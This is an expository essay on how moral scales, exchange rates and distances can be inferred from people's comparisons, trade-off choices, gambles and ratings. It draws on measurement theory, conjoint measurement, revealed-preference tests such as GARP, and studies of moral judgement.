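# Inferring a moral metric from comparisons and trade-off judgements

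## What a moral metric is and what it means to infer one

A moral metric is a numerical structure that would account for someone's moral judgements. People often make such judgements without numbers. Someone may think that murder is worse than fraud, and fraud worse than littering, without knowing how much worse. Psychologists have nevertheless tried to infer numbers from comparisons of crimes, and computer scientists have tried to infer them from choices about which patient should get a kidney. Before examining their methods, we need to know what numbers, if any, a simple ranking supports.

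### What a ranking supports

Any three rising numbers will reproduce the ranking of littering, fraud and murder. Scores of 1, 5 and 8 fit it, and their squares, 1, 25 and 64, fit it equally well, but the relative distances between the acts change. On the first list, fraud is closer to murder (3 points away) than to littering (4 points). On the second, it is closer to littering (24 points against 39). The mean of littering and murder also moves from below fraud on the first list to above it on the second.

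The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can change in any way that keeps their order, so one can say that murder is worse than fraud, but not by how much. Stevens admitted that psychologists average ordinal numbers anyway, often with useful results, but the averages are wrong to the extent that the true gaps between ranks are unequal.

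On an interval scale, differences can be compared, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. You can multiply every number by the same positive amount and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose further questions had established 1, 5 and 8 as interval-scale values for littering, fraud and murder. Adding 6 to each gives 7, 11 and 14, which are equally valid. The gaps are still 4 and 3, so fraud is closer to murder than to littering on both sets of numbers. But we can't conclude that murder is eight times as bad as littering, because its value is eight times as large on the first set and only twice as large on the second.

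Calling one act "eight times as bad" as another requires a ratio scale, like those used for length, which has a meaningful zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying every value by the same positive number. For wrongness, the natural zero would be an act with nothing wrong in it. A ratio scale also requires some way to determine that two ratios are equal, because Stevens tied each type of scale to an operation that somebody can carry out.

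Even an ordinal scale requires judgements that meet two conditions, which Luce and Suppes give in *Representational Measurement Theory*. The judgements must be transitive, so if murder is at least as bad as fraud, and fraud at least as bad as littering, then murder is at least as bad as littering. They must also be connected, meaning that the person judges at least one of any two acts to be at least as bad as the other. Someone who finds treason and cruelty impossible to compare breaks the second condition. A single list of numbers can't represent that person's judgements, because it would either rank one act above the other or make them equal.

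People once argued bitterly about whether any of this counts as measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Norman Campbell held that ordering alone has too little structure to justify numbers, and that sensations can only be ordered, since nobody can lay two of them end to end like rods. The same objection applies to wrongness. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey answered it by showing how to measure two attributes from their joint effect, without physically adding anything, provided that the joint effects follow certain patterns. A verdict on an act with both good and bad features looks like a joint effect of this kind, but whether real verdicts follow the patterns has to be tested.

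### Scales, exchange rates and distances

An investigator may want to infer a moral scale, a set of exchange rates, or a moral distance. A moral scale assigns a single number to each act or outcome, as the lists above do. An exchange rate is how much of one moral good makes up for the loss of one unit of another. A moral distance is a number for how different two cases are morally.

Kidney allocation shows how a scale and an exchange rate are related. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe a study in which people choose which of two patients gets the one available kidney. In one pair both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A has waited five years and has three elderly dependents, while patient B has waited one year, has no dependents and works longer hours. Suppose, purely for illustration,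 that a person's scale is

value = 3 × (years of life gained) + 1 × (years waited).

One year of life then makes up for three years of waiting. Doubling or squaring the values changes the numbers on the scale but leaves this rate at three, because patients who tied before still tie. Exchange rates therefore do not require an interval scale of overall value, but they do require goods with their own units, such as years. The rate may also vary; for example, a person might give up less waiting for the fortieth year of life than for the first. A full set of exchange rates determines which patients tie and, if more of each good is better, how the rest rank, but not how much stronger one patient's claim is than another's.

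A scale also gives a distance between any two cases, which is the difference between their values with the sign dropped. With littering at 1, fraud at 5 and murder at 8, the distances are 4, 3 and 7. The scale has to be at least an interval scale for these distances to mean much. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone already spoke of "distances" between crimes in this sense in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. But distances alone don't determine the scale, because they don't show which case is better. The distance from fraud to murder is the same as the distance from murder to fraud, so the three distances fit equally well with murder at the bottom of the scale and littering at the top.

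Distances can also represent information that a single scale cannot. A person might judge a betrayal and a theft equally serious but still regard them as very different wrongs. Three cases that are all equally far from one another cannot lie on one line and need at least a plane. In mathematics, only a distance is a metric, but the looser use of the word covers all three structures.

### Working back from the answers

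An investigator who knew a person's scale could easily predict their answers. In the usual model, as Keswani and colleagues write it, the person prefers case x to case x′ exactly when u(x) > u(x′), where u is the scale. Economists call u a utility function, but the model does not assume utilitarianism, since u can give weight to a patient's past misconduct as well as to years of life.

The actual task is the reverse, to infer u from the answers, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. In *I is for Inverse Problems*, the numerical analyst Patrick Farrell shows why this is hard with the example that if someone picks numbers that sum to 27, nobody can recover them from the sum alone. Thurstone had noticed the same reversal in his own field. An experimenter who studies hearing knows how loud the tones are and wants to know how well people tell them apart, whereas one who studies crimes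 must find the equivalent of loudness for each crime.

In 1923, Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions for a well-posed problem. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ill-posed problems* lists them as follows: a solution exists, there is only one, and a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. Each condition raises a question about moral judgements.

Sometimes no metric fits a person's answers. If the person who ranked murder, fraud and littering then says that littering is worse than murder, no assignment of numbers would produce all of their answers. A metric can also fit poorly because the investigator chose the wrong kind of formula. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who decided by a short series of yes-or-no tests, then fitted their decisions with a formula that adds up weighted features. Even the best such formula made many errors, although the simulated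 people followed a definite rule.

The set of numbers that fits a person's answers is usually not the only one that does, as the squared list showed. The other sets are harmless if the aim is only to predict the next answer, and Keswani and colleagues separate the aim of recovering u from that of mimicking its decisions. They matter if the aim is to say what a person values. More data of the same kind may not help. Farrell recalls that Marc Kac asked in 1966 whether one can hear the shape of a drum, and that Carolyn Gordon and colleagues later found two different shapes with the same tones, so even a complete record of the tones may not determine the shape. A quantity is identified only when no other value fits the data and the stated assumptions equally well.

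A small change in the answers can greatly change the inferred metric. Suppose a person scores patients using a × (years of life gained) + b × (years waited). They give 20 to a patient with 10 years of each, and 20.5 to a patient with 10 years gained and 10.5 waited. The only weights that fit are a = 1 and b = 1. If they had given the second patient 21, the only fit would have been a = 0 and b = 2, which gives years of life no weight. The weights are this sensitive because the two patients are so alike that the answers barely separate the effects of the two features.

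The standard remedy is regularisation, which gives up an exact fit for a steadier one. The investigator chooses the weights that make

(squared error in the scores) + α × (a² + b²)

as small as possible, where α sets how strongly the formula favours small weights. With α = 1, the first pair of answers gives weights of about 0.99 and 1.01, and the second about 0.94 and 1.08. The violent jump has gone. But a person who truly gave no weight to years of life, and answered 20 and 21 with perfect accuracy, now appears to care about both features almost equally. Farrell calls regularisation an arbitrary and rather subjective choice, and in this setting part of what one chooses is a moral assumption about the person. The alternative Farrell describes is Bayesian: report a probability for every set of weights instead of a single best one. Here that would show the sum of the weights to be close to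 2 and the split between them to be nearly unknown, which seems the more honest answer.

### Nozick's moral structures

In *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1968) looked for a structure that would generate a person's judgements about which acts are impermissible. He hoped it would both describe people and support normative inquiry, as decision theory does.

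Nozick saw that it can be too easy to find a function that fits a person's moral judgements. If we assign 1 to every act that the person's moral theory permits and 0 to every act it forbids, we can say that the person's morality consists in maximising this number. He called such a function "gimmicky" because it mirrors the theory's verdicts and was made up for that purpose.

His own structure starts from two lists of features, wrong-making and right-making, and from judgements that some features outweigh others. Alternatives complicate it. Lying to a pursuer may be permissible if nothing else will save the victim, and impermissible if simply reasoning with the pursuer would work. What counts is whether the extra good of an act is worth its extra wrong, and to state that Nozick needed to compare differences. Let W stand for the weight of an act's wrong-making features and R for the weight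 of its right-making ones. Suppose that in acts A and B alike the good outweighs the wrong, that A has more of both than B, and that a person judges A impermissible when B is available. Nozick infers that

W(A) − W(B) > R(A) − R(B).

He argued that with enough inequalities of this kind, one could build an interval scale of moral weight without asking anyone about gambles or probabilities. One testable consequence is, roughly, that a person who rejects A when B is available, and B when C is available, should reject A when C is available.

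The inference depends on the rule Nozick assumed. In one of his examples, one act has 52 units of good and 50 of wrong, and another has 2 of good and 1 of wrong. A rule of maximising the net balance forbids the second act. Nozick's rule does not, because the second act involves less wrong than the first. An investigator who assumed the wrong rule would therefore infer false inequalities from sincere verdicts.

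Nozick wanted one theorem to show that suitable numbers exist and another to show how far they are unique, which are the two basic problems that Luce and Suppes name, but he left the axioms for another occasion. He also left open whether two moral views with the same general structure can differ in any interesting way if they give the same judgement on every possible act. A year later he added what he called a gnomic footnote, doubting the programme. Complete success, he wrote, would have produced a "Tractatus Logico-Ethicus", when what was needed was perhaps an "Ethical Investigations". The titles allude to Ludwig Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus* and his later *Philosophical Investigations*, in which he turned against the tidy logical system of the first book.

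### Stated judgements, behaviour and what is right

A moral metric can also be inferred from behaviour, which can disagree with people's answers to questions. In the experiment behind *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it, without knowing that the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) also found that real decisions sharply contradicted hypothetical ones, but the gap narrowed as participants received more of the context, including what they personally stood to gain. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from descriptions that leave out context. In the more recent *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, hypothetical answers moderately predicted choices in a real dilemma.

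The participants in that last experiment faced the dilemma twice, and about a third of them changed their choice the second time, mostly to spread the harm fairly among the potential targets. This is a problem for the model in which u(x) > u(x′) settles every choice. The model assumes separability, meaning that the right answer in one case does not depend on what is done in other cases, and these participants apparently disagreed. An investigator who looked only at the two choices would judge them inconsistent, even though the participants may have been following a principle of fairness.

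Behaviour is not clearly better evidence of moral judgements than stated answers, because people sometimes do what they think is wrong. We can infer a moral judgement from a choice only if we assume that the chooser acted on one. Stated answers avoid this problem, but the speaker sacrifices nothing by giving them.

Neither source shows what is right. Thurstone said that he was measuring how serious people judged crimes to be, and that those people might be quite wrong. A metric inferred from judgements describes the people who made them, and it would take a separate argument to show that they or others ought to follow it.

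The investigator first chooses questions that can determine the structure wanted, and then tests whether the answers fit a single ordering. If they do, paired judgements can yield a scale of seriousness, trade-offs and behaviour can yield exchange rates, a fitted model can yield weights for the features of a case, and judgements of similarity can yield distances. The investigator then checks for answers that misrepresent what people value. It makes sense to combine several people's metrics and ask what authority the result has only after this check.

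## What each kind of question can determine

A person could rank a thousand acts by seriousness without giving any information about how far apart two of them are. More answers of the same kind don't help. An investigator who wants more than an order has to ask about the gaps between acts, about options that give up some of one good for more of another, or about gambles, and each of these questions brings its own assumptions. (Questions about how alike two cases are lead to distances, which need separate methods.)

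### Rankings and comparisons of gaps

A ranking determines a scale only up to a strictly increasing change, such as squaring positive scores. A finite list always has a scale if the judgements are transitive and connected, because we can give the lowest act 1, the next 2, and so on. But when options vary continuously, a ranking may have no scale. Suppose that someone choosing between patients always prefers the one who would gain more years of life, however small the difference, and looks at waiting time only to break ties. Each possible number of years gained would then need its own interval on the number line, to hold the scores for different waiting times. There are uncountably many such numbers, but the line has room for only countably many separate intervals. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a scale exists if the ranking is continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes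 to two options never reverse a clear preference between them. A moral view that gives one value absolute priority over another breaks this condition.

The investigator can ask about gaps directly, for example whether fraud is further above littering than murder is above fraud. An interval scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so we can set littering at 0 and murder at 1. If the person answers yes, fraud lies above 0.5, and further gap comparisons among these three acts can't narrow its position.

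Further acts narrow the range. Suppose the person can name an act exactly halfway between littering and murder, say a certain robbery, which then gets 0.5. An act halfway between the robbery and murder gets 0.75, and one halfway between the robbery and that act gets 0.625. If the person ranks fraud just above the robbery and below the act at 0.625, its value is between those two numbers. Each midpoint halves the range, so ten of them locate fraud to within a thousandth. Comparisons of gaps therefore fix an interval scale only if there are enough acts to serve as midpoints. Thefts of different sums might fill the space between minor crimes, but it is harder to think of acts just below murder.

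The answers also have to be consistent with each other. If A is further above B than D is above E, and B is further above C than E is above F, then A must be further above C than D is above F. A gap must also be the same size whichever end the person starts from. Seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, reported in *Reluctance to Downplay*, give some reason to doubt that it is. When participants moved up from a lesser wrong to a greater one, they readily condemned the greater one more. When they moved down from the greater wrong, they separated the two less and often condemned the lesser one just as strongly, perhaps because calling an act less bad can look like excusing it. It therefore makes sense to ask about gaps in both directions and compare the answers.

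Nozick's inequalities are comparisons of gaps too, although he inferred them from verdicts about which acts are permissible.

### Exchange rates from options with two goods

As the kidney example suggested, a ranking does identify exchange rates if the options contain different amounts of two goods. The general proof is short. Let v(x, y) be a person's scale for options with x units of one good and y units of the other, and let w = φ(v), where φ is any strictly increasing function. Suppose that two options tie on v:

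v(x, y) = v(x − a, y + b).

Here b extra units of the second good make up for losing a units of the first. Since φ gives two numbers the same value only when they are equal, options tie on w exactly when they tie on v. Every scale that fits the ranking therefore gives the same exchange rate, b units of the second good for a units of the first.

The same holds for very small trades, provided the scales are smooth. The exchange rate at a given point is the slope of v in x divided by its slope in y. Replacing v with w multiplies both slopes by φ′(v), which cancels in the division.

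An exchange rate exists only if the person is willing to trade. Someone who considers waiting time only to break ties would not give up a year of life for any amount of it, so they have no exchange rate between the two.

Few people can name the exact point at which two options tie, but simple choices put limits on the exchange rate. Suppose a person must decide whom to spare in a war, and that every civilian counts for the same amount c and every soldier for the same amount s, so the exchange rate c/s is constant. The person would spare 3 civilians rather than 4 soldiers, so 3c > 4s and c/s > 4/3. They would also spare 3 soldiers rather than 2 civilians, so 3s > 2c and c/s < 3/2. For this person, a civilian is worth between 1.33 and 1.5 soldiers.

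A good next question would be whether to spare 5 civilians or 7 soldiers. Choosing the civilians would put the rate between 1.4 and 1.5, and choosing the soldiers would put it between 1.33 and 1.4. Narrowing the range further would require larger groups, such as 12 civilians against 17 soldiers, and people may find such choices hard to take seriously.

Without constant exchange rates, we can infer much less from the two original answers. Imagine someone for whom sparing one, two or three civilians is worth 1, 2 and 4, while sparing one, two, three or four soldiers is worth 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. This person gives the same two answers, sparing 3 civilians rather than 4 soldiers (4 against 3) and 3 soldiers rather than 2 civilians (2.5 against 2), but would spare one soldier rather than one civilian (1.5 against 1). One check is to double both groups. If the rate is constant, anyone who spares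 3 civilians rather than 4 soldiers should also spare 6 rather than 8. A longer list of answers may rule out every possible rate, so the investigator should run a consistency test such as GARP (the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference) before fitting anything.

### Features without units

Soldiers and years of life come in units. Recklessness doesn't, so nobody can ask how many units of it are as bad as a broken leg. Luce and Tukey's method, called additive conjoint measurement, finds units for such features from a ranking of their combinations. Suppose a person ranks nine ways of injuring a stranger, from 1 for the least wrong to 9 for the most wrong:

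| | Careless | Reckless | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bruise** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Broken finger** | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **Broken leg** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

We want to give points to each injury and each state of mind so that the sums reproduce this ranking. This is possible only if the injuries rank in the same order whatever the state of mind, and the states of mind rank in the same order whatever the injury. This condition is called single cancellation. The table meets it, since the ranks rise along every row and down every column. Some moral judgements violate it, such as the view that enjoyment makes a kind act better and a cruel act worse.

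Double cancellation is stricter. Write B, F and L for the points of the three injuries, and C, R and D for the three states of mind. The person ranks a careless broken finger (3) as worse than a reckless bruise (2), and a reckless broken leg (8) as worse than a deliberate broken finger (7). So

F + C > B + R

L + R > F + D.

If we add the two lines and cancel F and R, we get L + C > B + D, which means a careless broken leg would have to be worse than a deliberate bruise. The person ranked them the other way round (4 and 5), so no assignment of points can reproduce the table.

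Suppose the person swaps those two acts, putting the deliberate bruise at 4 and the careless broken leg at 5. Points of 0, 5 and 8 for the injuries and 0, 4 and 6 for the states of mind then reproduce the whole ranking. Because the swap involves only two neighbouring acts, a single hasty answer could decide whether someone's judgements look additive. An investigator who finds a violation should repeat the question before drawing conclusions.

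The corrected ranking also contains information about gaps, although the person only ranked acts. A careless broken leg (5) is less wrong than a reckless broken finger (6), so going from a broken finger to a broken leg adds less wrongness than going from careless to reckless. A reckless bruise (2) is less wrong than a careless broken finger (3), so going from careless to reckless adds less than going from a bruise to a broken finger. But the ranking doesn't determine the exact sizes of these steps. If the states of mind get 0, 10 and 12 points, the ranking is the same whether the injuries get 0, 11 and 14 points or 0, 11 and 20.

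To fix the sizes, the investigator needs finer gradations of injury, and can use the step from careless to reckless as the unit. The investigator first finds an injury that is exactly as wrong when caused carelessly as a bruise is when caused recklessly. That injury is one unit worse than a bruise. The next injury to find is exactly as wrong when caused carelessly as the one-unit injury is when caused recklessly, so it is two units worse than a bruise. Repeating this gives a series of injuries at equal intervals. Luce and Tukey proved that the points for both features form interval scales with a common unit if the judgements meet the cancellation conditions, the matching levels always exist, and enough steps will eventually pass any injury. A finite set of levels doesn't guarantee this, and *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when the points are still unique.

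Even then, addition is partly a convention. Luce and Narens (1983) note that classical physics conventionally represents such combinations as products, and that taking logarithms turns the products into sums. We can go the other way with the points above by raising 2 to the power of each number and multiplying the results. The ranking stays the same, but a deliberate injury is now 64 times as wrong as a careless one instead of 6 points worse. So we can't tell from this kind of ranking whether intention adds to the wrongness of an injury or multiplies it.

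### Choices between lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained an interval scale by asking about gambles. Suppose 100 people are in danger. One plan saves some of them for certain, and the other has a 50% chance of saving all 100 and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The investigator varies the number saved by the first plan until the respondent finds the two plans equally good, say at 40. If saving nobody has value 0 and saving everyone has value 1, then saving 40 has value 0.5, the expected value of the gamble. Gambles with other probabilities give values for other numbers of people.

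These values can be changed in far fewer ways than the numbers in a simple ranking. Squaring them, for example, lowers the value of saving 40 people from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves the gamble at 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, so the two no longer tie. The only changes that preserve every tie between gambles are multiplying all the values by the same positive number and adding a constant, so the values form an interval scale.

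In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose ranking of gambles is transitive and connected and meets two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then replacing B with A in a gamble, without changing any of the chances, gives a gamble that is at least as good.

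Moral judgements often seem to violate independence. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a kidney, so that giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other. Independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving the kidney to the first. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fair. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 against another economist, John Harsanyi, who had used the theory of gambles to defend utilitarianism.

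Harsanyi imagined an observer who ranks gambles that affect several people. In 1955 he proved that if the observer and all the people meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the observer is indifferent whenever everyone affected is indifferent, then the observer's scale is a weighted sum of the individual scales. The observer appears to be adding up everyone's welfare, with the weights as exchange rates between people, but the weights have no definite meaning until someone fixes the unit of each person's scale. Doubling one person's numbers and halving that person's weight leaves every total unchanged.

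Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a sum of these numbers need not be a sum of welfare. The numbers come from preferences between gambles, so they may partly reflect a person's attitude to risk. In the example of the 100 people, saving 40 may be half as good as saving everyone. Or every life may count equally, so that saving 40 is only 40% as good, and the person may dislike gambling with lives. The person would make the same choices in either case. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking of gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern picked out the one that ranks them by expected value. It takes a separate argument to show that these numbers also measure how good the outcomes are.

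The philosopher John Broome offered such an argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He applied the conditions to the ranking of prospects by how good they are, whereas Harsanyi had applied them to preferences. Saying that saving 40 people is "40% as good" requires some idea of amounts of goodness, and Broome argued that our ordinary idea is too vague for this. He thought we can make it precise by looking at how goods weigh against each other in uncertain prospects. The numbers from the lotteries then measure goodness because that is what we now mean by an amount of it. Broome called this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis and accepted that it doesn't follow from the theorem.

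Broome's reply works best if lotteries are the only source of numbers, but we can also ask the person to compare improvements directly. For example, we can ask whether going from 0 people saved to 40 is as great an improvement as going from 40 to 100. If the person says yes, the answer agrees with the lottery scale. If they say the second improvement is greater, no single interval scale can fit both this answer and their lottery answers, and Broome's proposal would mean setting the direct answer aside as too vague. That seems hard to justify if the person gives it confidently and repeatedly. Until the two kinds of answer agree, I think it is safer to read the lottery scale as a description of how someone weighs outcomes under risk.

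### When more choices settle the ordering

These uniqueness results assume that the investigator knows the person's whole ranking, but any real study collects only a finite number of answers. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) shows that collecting more answers doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Their example concerns someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones. Suppose each number is the share of people that a plan saves, from 0 to 1, and the investigator asks about many pairs of shares strictly between 0 and 1. A scale could start very high at 0, fall to its lowest point just before the smallest share tested, and then rise steadily without returning to its value at 0. That scale fits every answer but implies that saving nobody is better than saving everybody. Testing smaller shares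 only moves the lowest point closer to 0. Chambers and colleagues also prove that, whatever the person prefers, an investigator may end up concluding that the person is indifferent between all the options.

The investigator can avoid this by restricting the possible orderings in advance. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which the answers lead to a single ordering. The tested options must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the investigator must eventually ask about every pair of tested options. Every permitted ordering must be continuous and "locally strict", and the set of permitted orderings must be closed, meaning that a sequence of permitted orderings can't converge to a forbidden one. If some permitted ordering fits the answers at every stage, the investigator can choose any that fits each time,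 and the choices will converge to the same ordering.

An ordering is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This allows ties, but only ties that some tiny change would break, so it rules out whole regions in which everything ties.

Some moral views contain such regions. A doctor might hold that all patients who would gain at least ten years of life have equal claims to a kidney, however much more than ten years they would gain. Two patients who would gain 15 and 20 years then tie. If the investigator forces a choice, the doctor has to pick someone, perhaps the patient on the left of the screen. The investigator can't detect the tie from this choice, because a person who picks x over y may have found y just as good. For the same reason, any set of choices is consistent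 with the person finding all the options equally good. Allowing people to answer "equal" would help, but it would take the study beyond the setting of the theorem.

The conditions are met if people strictly prefer an option with more of every good and their preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity. This assumption is plausible for lives saved, but much less so where people don't agree on what counts as an improvement. Chambers and colleagues give the example of choosing between schools, where the assumption would require everyone to rank the schools the same way. Moral conflicts such as loyalty against honesty look more like the choice between schools, so extra answers offer less assurance there.

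Chambers and colleagues extend the result to people who make mistakes. The investigator draws pairs of options at random and picks the permitted ordering that contradicts the fewest answers. As the number of answers grows, this ordering is increasingly likely to be close to the person's real one. The investigator doesn't need to know how often the person errs, provided that the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one in every pair and that exact ties almost never come up.

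However, the number of answers needed may be very large. Chambers and colleagues give a number of questions that is guaranteed to be enough. For lotteries over three outcomes, if the chance of a correct answer rises in proportion to the difference in value, this number grows with the twentieth power of the precision wanted, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by about a million. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a study may well need fewer questions, particularly if the investigator chooses them cleverly instead of drawing them at random.

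Even complete success would yield only an ordering, not an interval scale. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) explain in *Recovering Utility* that many different scales describe the same choices. Lottery choices restrict the scale much more, but they also don't determine its zero or unit, so Chambers and colleagues fix these by requiring the values to sum to zero and their squares to sum to one.

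Even a scale that is unique in theory may be impossible to recover in practice. Chambers and colleagues show that a series of scales can fit more and more of a person's choices and still converge on something other than the person's scale. This can happen simply because the units are chosen carelessly. If we divide a person's true scale by 1, 2, 3 and so on, each result ranks everything correctly, but the values shrink towards zero, where everything ties. For choices between uncertain sums of money, Chambers and colleagues prove that recovering the ordering is enough to recover the usual kinds of scale, because everyone can be assumed to prefer more money. Thurstone instead obtained an interval scale by making assumptions about the random errors in people's comparisons.

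### Ratings on a labelled scale

Moral psychologists usually ask a simpler question, which is how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The answers are numbers, but they don't replace the methods above, because the labels have no fixed meaning. As Chituc (2025) points out, a big dog is still smaller than a small house. We judge the size of each by the standards of its kind, and people may judge wrongs the same way.

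Vladimir Chituc, a cognitive scientist, tested this in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026). In nine experiments, participants readily rated a cruel, humiliating prank as at least as immoral as an internationally recognised war crime that involved murder. It is hard to believe that they really thought so. According to Chituc, participants rated the war crime as worse only when they saw both acts. Presumably those who saw only one compared it with similar acts, the prank with other pranks and the war crime with other atrocities.

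The absurd result disappeared when participants used magnitude estimation, a method from psychophysics in which people compare each item with an explicit benchmark. If the benchmark is stealing a wallet and counts as 10, for example, an act that seems twice as wrong gets 20. The war crime then came out as worse whether or not the same people judged both acts. The choice of method can also matter in less extreme cases. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* re-examines a recent study of moral luck, or whether we blame people for results they could not control. Magnitude estimation supported essentially the opposite conclusion from the ratings.

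Ratings can mislead even if everyone understands the labels in the same way, because the steps between them may differ in size. Suppose that intent raises the rating of one kind of wrong from 2 to 4, and that of another kind from 6 to 9. Intent seems to matter more for the second kind if we compare the ratings themselves, but more for the first if we compare their logarithms, which keep the same order. A related problem has come up in research on whether intent plays different roles in different kinds of wrong. Kupfer and colleagues found no significant difference. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reports that the difference in their data becomes significant under a model that treats the ratings as ordered categories, and a close replication also found a small difference.

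Magnitude estimation assumes that people choose numbers in proportion to how wrong they find the acts. A benchmark stops the standard of comparison from shifting, but it doesn't show that "20" means twice as wrong as "10". One test is whether the ratios multiply. If someone finds fraud 3 times as wrong as littering, and murder 10 times as wrong as fraud, they should find murder 30 times as wrong as littering.

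### The question types compared

| Question | What the answers can identify | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two acts is worse? | An order | The judgements are transitive and connected |
| Is A further above B than C is above D? | An interval scale | Gaps add up, and there are enough acts to fill them |
| Which of two options with different amounts of two goods is better? | Exchange rates, or a range for them | The person will trade one good for the other; a range from a few answers also needs a constant rate |
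| How do all combinations of two features rank? | Interval scales for both features, with a common unit | The features contribute separately, as double cancellation requires, and come in fine gradations |
| Which of two gambles is better? | An interval scale of outcomes | Independence; reading the scale as goodness also requires something like Broome's hypothesis |
| How wrong is this act, from 1 to 7? | At most an order | The labels keep the same meaning from one act to the next |
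| How many times as wrong as the benchmark is this act? | A ratio scale | People choose numbers in proportion to wrongness |

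## Testing whether judgements fit a single ordering

Before fitting numbers, an investigator has to check that a person's answers could all come from one ordering. With simple comparisons, this means looking for cycles that break transitivity, such as judging murder worse than fraud, fraud worse than littering, and littering worse than murder.

A few comparisons are a weak test of whether judgements fit a single ordering. Three acts form three pairs, which can be answered in eight ways. Only two of these form a cycle, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would pass 75% of the time. With five acts there are ten pairs, and random answers would pass only about 12% of the time. Trade-offs between two goods need a test that uses fewer comparisons, because there are too many combinations of goods to compare in pairs. The usual test comes from consumer economics, where a single purchase shows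 that the consumer ranks it at least as high as everything else they could have afforded.

### What a choice reveals

A government might be able to end a war in several ways, each saving a different number of civilians and soldiers. We can write each outcome as (c, s), where c is the number of civilians saved and s the number of soldiers, both in millions. In one situation the available outcomes lie on the line 2c + s = 8, so saving one more civilian means saving two fewer soldiers. A person picks (3, 2). This directly reveals that they find (3, 2) at least as right as anything else on the line, including (2, 4).

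If we assume that saving more people is better, we can also use the choice to compare (3, 2) with outcomes below the line. The outcome (2, 4) is better than (2, 3) because it saves one million more soldiers and just as many civilians. So the person must find (3, 2) better than (2, 3).

In a second situation the line is 0.5c + s = 4, so saving one more civilian means giving up only half a soldier, and the same person picks (2, 3). They could have picked (3, 2.5), which is better than (3, 2), so they must find (2, 3) better than (3, 2). This contradicts their first choice. It is also odd that they saved fewer civilians when saving each one meant giving up fewer soldiers.

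The general rule treats the numbers in front of c and s as prices. A choice reveals that the chosen outcome is at least as good as any that costs the same, and strictly better than any that costs less. At the first prices, (3, 2) costs 8 and (2, 3) costs 7. At the second prices, (2, 3) costs 4 and (3, 2) costs 3.5. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids any chain of these comparisons that leads from an outcome back to itself if at least one of them is strict.

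The chain may pass through several choices. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, give an example with three:

| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |
| (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 5), (0, 7) | (0, 7) |

In the first situation the person picks (2, 2) over (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3). In the second the person picks (1, 3) over (0, 7). Together these choices indirectly reveal that (2, 2) is better than (0, 7), although neither list contains both. In the third situation the person picks (0, 7) over (2, 3), which is better than (2, 2). This implies the opposite ranking, so no single ordering fits all three choices.

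Guzmán and colleagues count 15 violations in this loop, because any two of its five outcomes contradict each other and each outcome comes out better than itself. Changing the last choice to (2, 3) would remove all 15. The number of violations therefore measures how far a contradiction spreads, and one careless click can produce many. Checking only whether a violation exists is often quicker. According to Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, it is enough to check the choices in pairs if there are only two goods and the options lie on straight lines. Here the second and third choices already conflict, since (0, 7) was chosen over (1, 5), which is better than (1, 3), but (1, 3) was chosen over (0, 7).

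The economist Sydney Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious a contradiction is. We assume that each choice reveals something only about outcomes that cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the war example, we learn about (2, 3) from the first choice only if e is at least 7/8, and about (3, 2) from the second only if e is at least 3.5/4. Both fractions equal 0.875, and at exactly that value the two outcomes tie, which is no contradiction, so the index is 0.875. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the shortfall from 1 as waste, because the person spends more than they need to for the result they get. In this case the person may be wasting an eighth of their opportunity to save lives.

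*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that choices can be inconsistent even when the index is 1. If the person picks (3, 2) from the first line and (1, 3) from the line c + 2s = 7, the choices violate GARP. But (3, 2) lies exactly on the second line, so even the slightest reduction in e excludes it and removes the contradiction, which leaves the index at 1.
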